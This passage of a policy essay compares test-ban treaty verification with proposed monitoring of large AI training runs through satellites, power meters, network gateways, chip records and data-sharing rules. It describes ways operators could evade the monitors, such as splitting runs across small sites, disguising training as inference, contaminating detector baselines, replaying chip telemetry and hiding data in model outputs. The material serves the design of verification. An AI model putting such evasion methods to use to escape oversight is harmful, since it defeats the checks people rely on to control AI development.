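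The CTBTO gains from outside research too. Bell told Oleson that signals a test-ban analyst treats as noise may be exactly what another scientist is looking for. A better method of finding those signals can also help the IDC remove them and search for smaller explosions. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, credited the CTBTO with building common standards for data quality among the world's scientists.

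### Why states resist opening the data

Most of the objections came up in 2005, when members argued over sharing tsunami data. Under the treaty, the Secretariat must make data available to all States Parties, and some members read this as excluding everyone else. The United States and others replied that the text does not forbid wider sharing. China and Israel, usually cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the tsunami trial, but members insisted on a humanitarian purpose and clearly defined recipients.

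Some governments feared that the CTBTO would turn into a disaster-warning agency. The March 2005 decision therefore stated that tsunami work must not divert the Commission from building the verification system. Other governments objected that a continuous service would bring the system closer to full operation while the treaty was not in force.

Brazil and Argentina argued that the United States would have less reason to ratify the treaty if it could have the data around the clock without ratifying. Most members were unconvinced, and one Western diplomat called tsunami warning "the wrong issue to play politics with".

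Cost was a smaller obstacle. The Secretariat estimated that sending raw data from some stations would cost at least $250,000 a year, not counting extra staff and hardware. That was about a quarter of one percent of its $105 million budget for 2005.

Radionuclide data raise another difficulty because air samples can reveal releases from a country's reactors and isotope factories. Russia's anger over the 2019 rocket accident suggests that some governments would object if anyone could download these measurements.

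Most of these objections are much weaker for old seismic recordings. The 2002 release to the International Seismological Centre is a precedent, and publishing all seismic data after a year or two would help scientists without giving non-members a live monitoring service. Immediate release would be more useful in a dispute like the one over Lop Nor, because independent seismologists could check an accusation at once. But members would be less likely to approve it, and pressing for it could make some station hosts less willing to cooperate.

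### Whether civil uses win political support

CTBTO officials have hoped that civil benefits would attract governments with little interest in nuclear testing to the treaty. Since the tsunami decision of November 2006, signatories have risen from 177 to 188 and ratifications from 137 to 179, but these increases do not show that civil uses persuaded any government. Ratifications were rising faster before the decision, with 17 in the preceding 22 months, though fewer states were left to ratify afterwards.

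The effect on the Annex 2 states is easier to judge. In November 2006, 34 of the 44 had ratified, and today 35 have. India is the most telling case, because it still hasn't signed, even though the 2004 tsunami hit it badly and it could have obtained the data by signing. In 2015 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, urged India's institutions in an Indian newspaper to begin scientific cooperation.

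Civil uses also give governments no particular reason to ratify the treaty, because they can obtain the data just by signing it. The United States has not ratified but has a tsunami agreement, and Russia kept its agreement after withdrawing its ratification in 2023. Brazil and Argentina were therefore right that sharing the data would not reward ratification. But refusing to share it would probably have achieved little. The United States was already entitled to IMS data as a signatory, and the governments that have not ratified have much larger military and political reasons for not ratifying.

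There is little sign that sharing tsunami data has helped the CTBTO financially. The warning centres pay nothing for the data. In the month when members approved the tsunami trial, the Bush administration was asking Congress for about $4 million less than the United States owed the CTBTO for the coming year. Twenty years later, with 22 countries receiving tsunami data, members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027.

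It is more plausible that sharing data for tsunami warnings encourages countries to host stations better. Necmioglu and colleagues note that the same national agency usually serves as both the NDC and the tsunami warning centre. That agency uses the data every day and has a practical reason to defend its budget. But a government can value data from other countries' stations and still not find the money to maintain its own. Indonesia was already receiving tsunami data in 2011, yet two of its auxiliary seismic stations fell out of service and resumed operations only in 2025.

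## What could serve as sensors for an AI agreement

The CTBT bans a physical event, so its negotiators could choose sensors that detect it. No comparable treaty exists for AI, but researchers have drafted several, and most would limit the training of large models. (Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and running the finished model is called inference.) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and monitoring any above 10²². That ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. States would also gather AI chips in monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together anywhere else.

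Most proposals target compute because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, a building and a lot of electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that inspectors can count compute and governments can withhold it. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

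### The size of a large training run

Suppose an agreement requires states to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a US executive order temporarily required reports. An H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts (MW). The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, including limits from three more 2025 proposals, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these three with the draft by Scher and colleagues.

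| Training compute | Rule | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban (Al Ramiah and colleagues); licence (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Report (former US order) | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | 290,000 | 400 MW |

An operator could split the 40 MW run over ten sites, each drawing 4 MW and looking like an ordinary commercial facility. The sites would have to exchange results constantly, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let groups of about 5,000 chips work together on a large run.

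Newer chips make the run easier to hide. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, had about 770,000 chips in July 2026 and drew nearly 1,000 MW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. If a chip sustained 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second at that power, the run would need only about 11,600 chips and 15 MW, or 1.5 MW per site if split evenly across ten sites.

The operator could also hide the run inside a very large declared site. Even if the chips at Colossus 2 were only as fast as H100s, the run would need 29,000 of them, less than 4 percent of the total, and the whole site could finish it in under four days.

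### Satellite images, exhaust and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment is often the easiest part to recognize from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to set a precise detection limit, but the cooling equipment gives a reason to expect one near 10 MW. Large cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW and look odd beside a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same rooftop chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container.

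Any state that has satellites or can buy images can use this method without the suspected state's permission. An operator can evade it by building small sites or disguising the cooling. Thermal images are also limited, because they show that a building releases heat but not what produced it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a 2026 study, examines whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance could find computers on the seabed.

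Some data centres can also be detected by their exhaust because they generate their own electricity. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure exhaust from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They averaged two weeks of images at a time, rotating each image so that the wind directions lined up, and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines arrived. The plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 it averaged 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the level they expected from the site's permit. At the permitted level, the satellite would not have detected the plume. Better filters would therefore hide one of the world's largest data centres from this method, and a site that takes its power from the grid has no such plume.

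Electricity companies could search their records for customers with a high, steady demand day and night. The companies would have to cooperate, which a hostile government could forbid, and a site with its own turbines might not appear in the records. The search would also pick out many innocent customers. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, the candidates would include millions of ordinary businesses.

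### Counting and guarding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because chips pass through a few factories before they disperse. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on ASML, the only manufacturer of the most advanced lithography machines. Their production and sales records could show how many chips exist and who bought them. Some of these companies are outside the countries most likely to be suspected, so a violator would have a harder time controlling the records.

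Chips already sold are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these performed like H100s, they could support more than 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Knowing who owns the chips also isn't enough to locate them, and buyers could resell or smuggle them.

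Governments could require data centres to submit hardware inventories, much as states give the IAEA itemized lists of their nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of this as low for now because no international body has the power to demand the lists. Krawec considers a public database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping information much easier to start, since researchers could build one without government consent.

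Inspectors could check an inventory by counting the chips on site, then install cameras, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a rack, to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. But chips look the same whatever they compute, so cameras would not reveal that a declared chatbot service was also training a banned model.

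### Power meters close to the chips

An inspector who can get inside the building can learn much more from its electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The best clue to training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

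They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing each disguise on a detector trained only on the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed inference with occasional updates to a small set of added parameters, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. These are good results for an early test, but they come from a single chip.

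An operator might disguise forbidden work in a way that nobody has tested. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. On one H200 chip, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

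This method also depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. In one test where training ran alongside inference, the detector then missed all of the training, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Inspectors could easily overlook this failure because the detector still recognized training that ran on its own.

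A single meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked this drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most likely path of a changing frequency through noisy data.

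The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, when the meter took at least two readings a second. The best disguise varied the amount of work between updates and hid the run in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method still caught 87 percent of such runs over a full day. The disguise made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93 percent more compute to get the same result. A 29,000-chip run would need about 56,000 chips or almost twice as long.

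All the power data in this study were simulated. The detector identifies training by a rhythm in power use, but some inference and non-AI work has a similar rhythm. An operator could hide the rhythm by using batteries to smooth the building's demand, though inspectors could respond by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder still, because the energy each operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. An operator can run the declared work efficiently, claim that it ran inefficiently, and spend the difference on hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much this could hide. Leaving out fans and other overheads, the limit set by energy is

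hidden share = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden,

where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. If the declared work uses half the capacity at between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules per operation, and hidden work costs 0.8, the hidden share can reach 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or a quarter of the machine's capacity.

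On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116 percent, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent when inspectors could rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions. At a site as large as Colossus 2, 5.9 percent is still equivalent to about 45,000 chips, more than enough for the 10²⁶ run.

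### Devices on the network links

Inspectors could instead check the data the chips receive and send. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes hashes of the passing traffic and sends only those to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to see whether it produces the same output.

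Random checks can catch false records even when inspectors examine very little of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

Simple optical splitters let each side watch what the other's devices send, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The gateway also rewrites unused parts of the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in those parts or in the timing. The operator can still hide messages in the AI model's answers, because reruns don't always reproduce an answer exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at 0.1 bit per token (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens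 a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from exporting the results of secret work. It would not directly detect work that stayed inside the building. Detecting that would require further devices on the links between chips. Another option is to restrict those links. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely while severely limiting the traffic between groups. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology.

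No one had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published the design, but they expected that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, describes rough agreement on a basic system of add-on devices and a secure cluster for checking declared work. The demonstrations were still at an early stage, and the field was short of engineers and money.

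### Reports from chips and people

A chip could report its location by signing a reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area without anyone visiting the site. But if the operator extracts the chip's private key, another device can send the replies from somewhere else.

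Chips can also report their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software identified training with about 98 percent accuracy, but detected it only 43 percent of the time under the most effective disguise. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reads these measurements and could replay old ones while the chip does something else.

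Signed reports would be more trustworthy if the chips had secure hardware to produce them. Some of the necessary features are already common, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that they may not withstand a determined state and that insecure chips might need replacing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates of when better hardware could be ready range from two years, with tens of millions of dollars in spending, to never.

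People can reveal things that meters don't record, such as why a company bought chips or whether a declared project is a cover. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods closest to being ready. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources without the other government's consent. But nobody can calculate the chance of success, which depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small secret site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

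### How these signals compare with the IMS

None of the AI signals has all four of the properties that help the IMS detect nuclear explosions. IMS stations can detect many explosions from outside the country that conducts them, fission products have few other sources, the network's different technologies can check one another, and the physics of an explosion does not change.

| Signal | Works from outside the border? | Few other sources? | Independent of other signals? | Stable over time? |
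|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and exhaust | Yes, mainly for large sites | No | Partly; both depend on energy use | No; sites can shrink |
| Electricity records | Only if utilities share them | No | Partly | No |
| Chip production and sales records | Yes, if the makers are abroad | Yes, for specialized chips | Yes | Fairly, while few companies make them |
| Cameras and seals | No | No; they show chips, not their work | Yes | Yes |
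| Power meters near the chips | No | Partly | Partly | No; new chips need new tests |
| Network devices | No | Yes, if inspectors can rerun the work | Yes | Partly |
| Signed chip reports | Yes, for location | Yes, if the key is safe | Partly | No; chip designs change |
| Human sources | Sometimes | Yes, if the source is reliable | Yes | Yes |

The biggest difference is in what can be detected from another country. China could not stop a station in Kazakhstan from recording ground motion in June 2020, but a training run sends no comparable wave across a border. Satellites can find a large building, and chip records can suggest who might own what is inside. To tell a banned training run from a permitted chatbot, someone needs access to the power supply, the network, the chips or the staff.

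Many proposals allow training below a compute threshold, so even a perfect training detector would not be enough. A permitted run and a forbidden one can look identical for weeks and differ only in total compute. Inspectors would therefore have to measure continuously, and a short gap could matter a great deal at a site that can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four days. Seismic monitoring is easier because a station only has to be working when the explosion happens.

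Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from chip security to intelligence gathering, so AI monitoring could have redundancy. But satellite images, exhaust, electricity records and power meters all depend on energy use, and an operator who reduced or disguised it could weaken several of them at once. Sensors inside a data centre would also share a gate, a power supply and an owner, which would make them much easier to disable together than IMS stations in different countries.

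Inspectors would also need to measure something that is changing quickly. Seismologists still use a magnitude formula from 1992, whereas the compute used to train leading models roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the compute threshold would have to fall to cover the same danger. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. Monitoring known chips is less vulnerable because inspectors already know where they are.

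Most of the useful sensors would therefore be on company premises, close to valuable models and customers' data. Even one meter at each data centre above 10 MW would mean 335 to 1,325 sites, according to the 2023 estimate, compared with the 321 stations planned for the IMS. Each site would need a reliable way to show that nobody had bypassed the meter, and the operator would control access to the site.

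## Whether shared data without verdicts would work for AI

Even if sensors in data centres could measure AI training reliably, governments would have to agree on who received the readings and who decided what they meant. The CTBTO offers its data to every member and leaves governments to decide what the data mean. Several writers on AI cite the test-ban system as a precedent, but nobody appears to have published a full design for an AI organization modelled on it.

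### Who has cited the test-ban system

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how governments verify non-proliferation treaties, US–Russian arms limits and test bans. Baker considers the IMS the strongest system for test bans and finds no known major failure in its record. That record is limited evidence of success, because a test too small for the network to detect would not be a known failure. Baker's advice for AI draws more on weapons inspections than on the IMS. AI chips would contain monitoring mechanisms, and inspectors would check them for tampering.

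The closest thing to a CTBTO-based design for AI is a sketch in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which Uppsala University published in June 2026. The paper examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected one another directly. For AI, it proposes a new organization with institutions like those of the chemical weapons treaty and a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that borrows from the CTBTO. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud-use patterns and readings that operators volunteered. The sketch does not specify which states would receive the data, or in what form.

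Others draw narrower lessons from the precedent. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says seismic monitoring made it possible to ban underground tests. That is roughly right, although negotiators were persuaded by the earlier trials, and most of the network was built after the treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the IMS and a 1988 experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods, as evidence that rivals can develop verification tools together.

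### Agencies that would judge

The more detailed proposals mostly follow the IAEA's model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor and inspect developers, and help countries benefit from AI. Under a companion agreement, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. A bad finding would therefore have immediate consequences, whereas the CTBTO's founders did not give its technical staff the power to make such findings.

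The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give its technical body even more power. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the body's decisions. Both countries would receive information about declared runs. Other governments would see sensitive information if the Council chose them to join its discussions.

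These proposals aim to stop dangerous training before it finishes, so they need a body that judges whether to permit it. A service that only distributes data cannot do that. A more modest agreement could work without a judge. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers one in which the United States and China would declare large training runs so that neither surprised the other. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with chip records and other monitoring. The CTBTO's division of labour suits this kind of agreement much better, since each government mainly wants to know what the other is doing.

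### Sensors in the hands of their hosts

An AI agreement could easily copy the CTBTO's common technical standards, equipment certification and digital signatures. Relying on hosts to run the sensors would be riskier than it is for nuclear tests, because no foreign station would record a training run that bypassed the meter. Each side would therefore need its own devices at the site, or meters that reliably reported tampering. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design, and use it to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

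MIRI, where Scher works, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) that inspectors could do some of the work in person until such devices are ready. This needs far more access than the CTBTO has today, since it currently cannot inspect anything without an invitation.

Private companies own most of the sites, whereas public institutions run many IMS stations. Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules and watched what left it. Governments also already make companies collect sensitive information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that cloud providers check who their large customers are, as banks must, and notes that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in such checks. The harder problem is that the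 government enforcing the law on a company may be the one under suspicion. If it wanted a secret training run, it could tell the company to help hide it.

### Why raw data are the hardest part

Kazakhstan loses almost nothing when other states see recordings from a seismometer on its territory. An AI data centre, however, may hold a company's unreleased model, its customers' files and an intelligence agency's work in the same building, and records of the computing could expose all of these. Even power readings can be revealing. Daley points out that apparently harmless reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how quickly it could mobilize them. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

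Some of this information has military value. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations. Satellites can already find these buildings, but live readings would show which ones were busy and when. Baker is less worried about disclosing locations, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those disclosures did not include a continuous record of what happened inside.

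The test-ban record partly supports the worry. If Russia considered a few air samples too sensitive to share after its 2019 rocket accident, it would consider detailed records from its AI laboratories much more sensitive.

Equal sharing also multiplies the chances of a leak. Suppose each member had a 1 percent chance of leaking the data in a given year, independently of the others. With two members, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2 percent. With 188 members, the number that have signed the CTBT, it would be

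1 − 0.99¹⁸⁸ ≈ 85 percent.

Besides exposing trade secrets, sending raw AI data to every member could spread the technology that the agreement was meant to contain. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored run, and to provide copies of the model on request. Nobody can build a bomb from a seismic recording, but a government that obtained this code, data and model could skip much of the work of building dangerous AI itself.

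Governments would expect this, and those with the most advanced AI would refuse to join or would send as little data as possible. Less data would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand still more intrusive checks. Daley thinks better monitoring could make this cycle worse, because software that is good at finding forbidden training is also good at finding secrets.

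### What members could receive instead

One reply is to design checks that reveal only what the agreement needs. Fist cites an X-ray scanner at Soviet missile factories, which measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail without showing the secret parts of their design. For AI, an operator could publish a hash of its chip records and keep the records private. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes another method, confidential computing, in which both sides inspect a program and then run it on private data from both. Each side learns the program's result but nothing else about the other's data. The board warns that the hardware may not withstand every attack by a state.

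Daley calls the general requirement "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate evidence about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites early work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but thinks it is still unproven whether a whole monitoring system could do the same against a determined government.

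These checks limit independent scrutiny, because states can learn only what the program was written to report. The test-ban system does not have this limit. Researchers were later able to find an overlooked wave from North Korea's 2006 test, for example, because the IDC had kept the full recordings. An AI agreement could require operators to store their records so that new programs could search them later, but it would depend on the operators to produce them.

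Another reply is to give some states or experts more access than others. The draft by Scher and colleagues favours the United States and China, which have the most to lose from a leak and could probably analyse the data best. But everyone else would have to trust them. If both wanted to overlook a violation, perhaps because each had committed one, no other government would have the evidence to object. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests permanent seats or extra decision-making power for the leading AI nations within a broader membership. Those nations may not join otherwise, but they could be given this power without exclusive access to the evidence.

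A jointly guarded data centre, which the UN board also discusses, would be fairer. Experts from any member state could study sensitive records inside it and take out only approved results. This would allow more scrutiny than a fixed program, though small states would have to find experts to send, and the hosts would have to trust the guards.

Sharing only yes-or-no results would protect secrets best, but it would leave outsiders very little to check. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP and three sites each contributed 4 × 10²⁵ to one training run, each site could truthfully report that it stayed below the limit, although the run used 1.2 × 10²⁶. Members could add up the figures if they received numbers. Repeated yes-or-no answers can also reveal secrets. If a state could keep asking whether a run had passed a level the state chose, ten answers would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original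 range.

| What members receive | What stays secret | What a doubtful state could check |
|---|---|---|
| All raw data | Almost nothing | Everything, using its own methods |
| Access inside a jointly guarded site | Most details, if the guards are reliable | Most things, if it can send experts |
| Results of an agreed program | Models and customers, if the hardware is secure | The program, but not the data |
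| Full data for a few states only | Details, from most members | Very little, unless it is one of the few |
| Compute totals with margins of error | Most details of the work | Whether the totals fit chip counts and satellite images |
| Yes or no | Nearly everything | Whether the answer carries a valid signature |

A combination of shared summaries and restricted detailed records would probably work best. Every member could receive compute totals, margins of error and a signed record of any gap in monitoring, together with hashes of the detailed records. The detailed records would stay at the site unless a dispute arose, and experts from several countries would then examine them under guard. This would keep part of what makes the CTBTO trustworthy, since all members would know that the evidence existed and that nobody had changed it. But states would lose the right to analyse all the evidence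 at home, which allowed NORSAR to check the American claim about Lop Nor within days.

### The same idea for solar geoengineering

A proposal for monitoring solar geoengineering copies the test-ban system more directly and mostly avoids the secrecy problem. Solar geoengineering here means spraying reflective particles about 20 kilometres up to cool the planet. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) calls the CTBT the closest architectural precedent for the monitoring it proposes. States would measure the particle layer directly and calculate how much it cooled the Earth, instead of relying on reports of how much each country had sprayed.

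The particles would also carry tags. Trace elements or isotopes would identify the declared batch, and a hidden signature known only to the coordinating authority and approved laboratories would identify the factory. All the measurements would go into a public database except the hidden signatures, presumably because publishing those would help forgers. This is more open than the CTBTO's practice of sharing data with member states.

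This openness is feasible because particles from every country mix in a shared atmosphere, where any state with suitable instruments can sample them without permission. States can record seismic waves from other countries in the same way. They can't observe the computing inside an AI data centre from outside without permission, so the public database is the part of the plan that suits AI least.

The proposed trials would carry over to AI better. Two or three states would first release small amounts of tagged particles and try to identify one another's. In later exercises, one participant would break its commitment by an amount announced beforehand, to see whether the others could detect the breach and trace its source. AI researchers could hide a training run in a cooperating data centre and see whether monitors could find it. The test would be stronger if the monitors did not know the run's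 start time or size.

Nobody has built the geoengineering system. Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, an Israeli organization studying the kind of particles the plan requires. Yahav and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that good measurement has not persuaded the remaining states to ratify the CTBT.

### What other countries would gain

Most countries have no frontier AI to monitor. The CTBT gave many of these countries a station to host, and all of them a right to recordings of earthquakes as well as explosions. An AI monitoring system would have less to offer them. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the main international AI initiatives, and argues that they will not accept binding rules unless they also get access to the technology. This could include shared computing facilities and help adapting open models to local languages. Stauffacher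 warns that many developing countries think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's similar promise of peaceful nuclear technology was never properly kept.

These countries would also need people to interpret the data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000, one engineer for each of the CTBT's 188 signatories would cost $94 million a year, about two-thirds of the CTBTO's budget. A central team that gave any member free technical help, as the IDC must, would be much cheaper. But because members would receive less raw data, they would depend on that team more than CTBTO members depend on the IDC.

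Civil benefits would be harder to provide than they were for the CTBTO. The same seismometer can record a nuclear test and help warn of a tsunami, but a power meter on an AI chip is of little use to a hospital or a bank, so incident warnings and shared safety research would have to be separate services. Stauffacher recommends common formats for reporting AI incidents, and Belfield describes how national AI safety institutes could share test methods and results. Both could start without a treaty and would give technical agencies a reason to work together regularly. Judging by the CTBTO's tsunami service, though, they would probably persuade few states to ratify a treaty.

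One advantage of having so few leading AI states is that an agreement between the United States and China could take effect once both had ratified it, and others could join later. Copying the CTBT's requirement for 44 ratifications would remove that advantage.

### Building first, while the target moves

The main lesson from the test-ban system may be to start building a monitoring system before governments agree on a treaty. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and recommends an incomplete AI verification system whose gaps governments could close quickly when they were ready. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, in the same interview as Fist, likewise argues that engineers can develop the tools before governments settle which risks to control.

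Much of the early work needs no diplomacy. Cankaya reports that engineers could build small but realistic demonstrations of network monitors from ordinary components. Programmable network cards would be easier to experiment with than custom chips, but less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technical advances, and some of them with existing hardware.

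Time is a serious objection to copying the IMS. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for two decades, and the IMS is still incomplete 30 years after the treaty opened for signature. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a rate that would increase it roughly a thousandfold in five years. Daley therefore wants short rounds of testing that national agencies or unofficial groups could begin separately. This seems realistic for meters and software, but it will not speed up what took the CTBTO longest, getting reluctant governments to allow stations on their territory.

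Better software would meanwhile make any fixed limit on compute less effective. If it halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a run that took 10²⁶ FLOP at first would take an eighth as much after three years. A 100-day run would then need about 3,600 H100 chips instead of 29,000, and a satellite search could miss a site drawing 5 MW. Daley adds that models can gain abilities without any new training run, by computing for longer when they answer.

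The CTBT avoids this problem by banning explosions of every size. An AI agreement would need a way to change its limits quickly. The CTBTO is a poor model for this because its policy-making bodies aim to decide by consensus, as VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7 CTBTO* (2024) explains. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit whenever tests show that developers have reached the same ability with less compute.

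A body that reports measurements would handle such changes better than one that reports only violations. The IDC must screen events by criteria that a state has chosen, and an AI centre could do the same with compute totals. If a government came to think that 10²⁵ FLOP was dangerous, it could apply that limit to past reports without waiting for others to agree, which it could not do with yes-or-no reports.

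### Whether a body without verdicts would be fast enough

A system that delivered data as quickly as the CTBTO's would be fast enough for an AI agreement, but the political steps are much slower. The Executive Council has four days to vote on an inspection. In that time, a data centre as large as Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the operator could then copy the model and move it anywhere.

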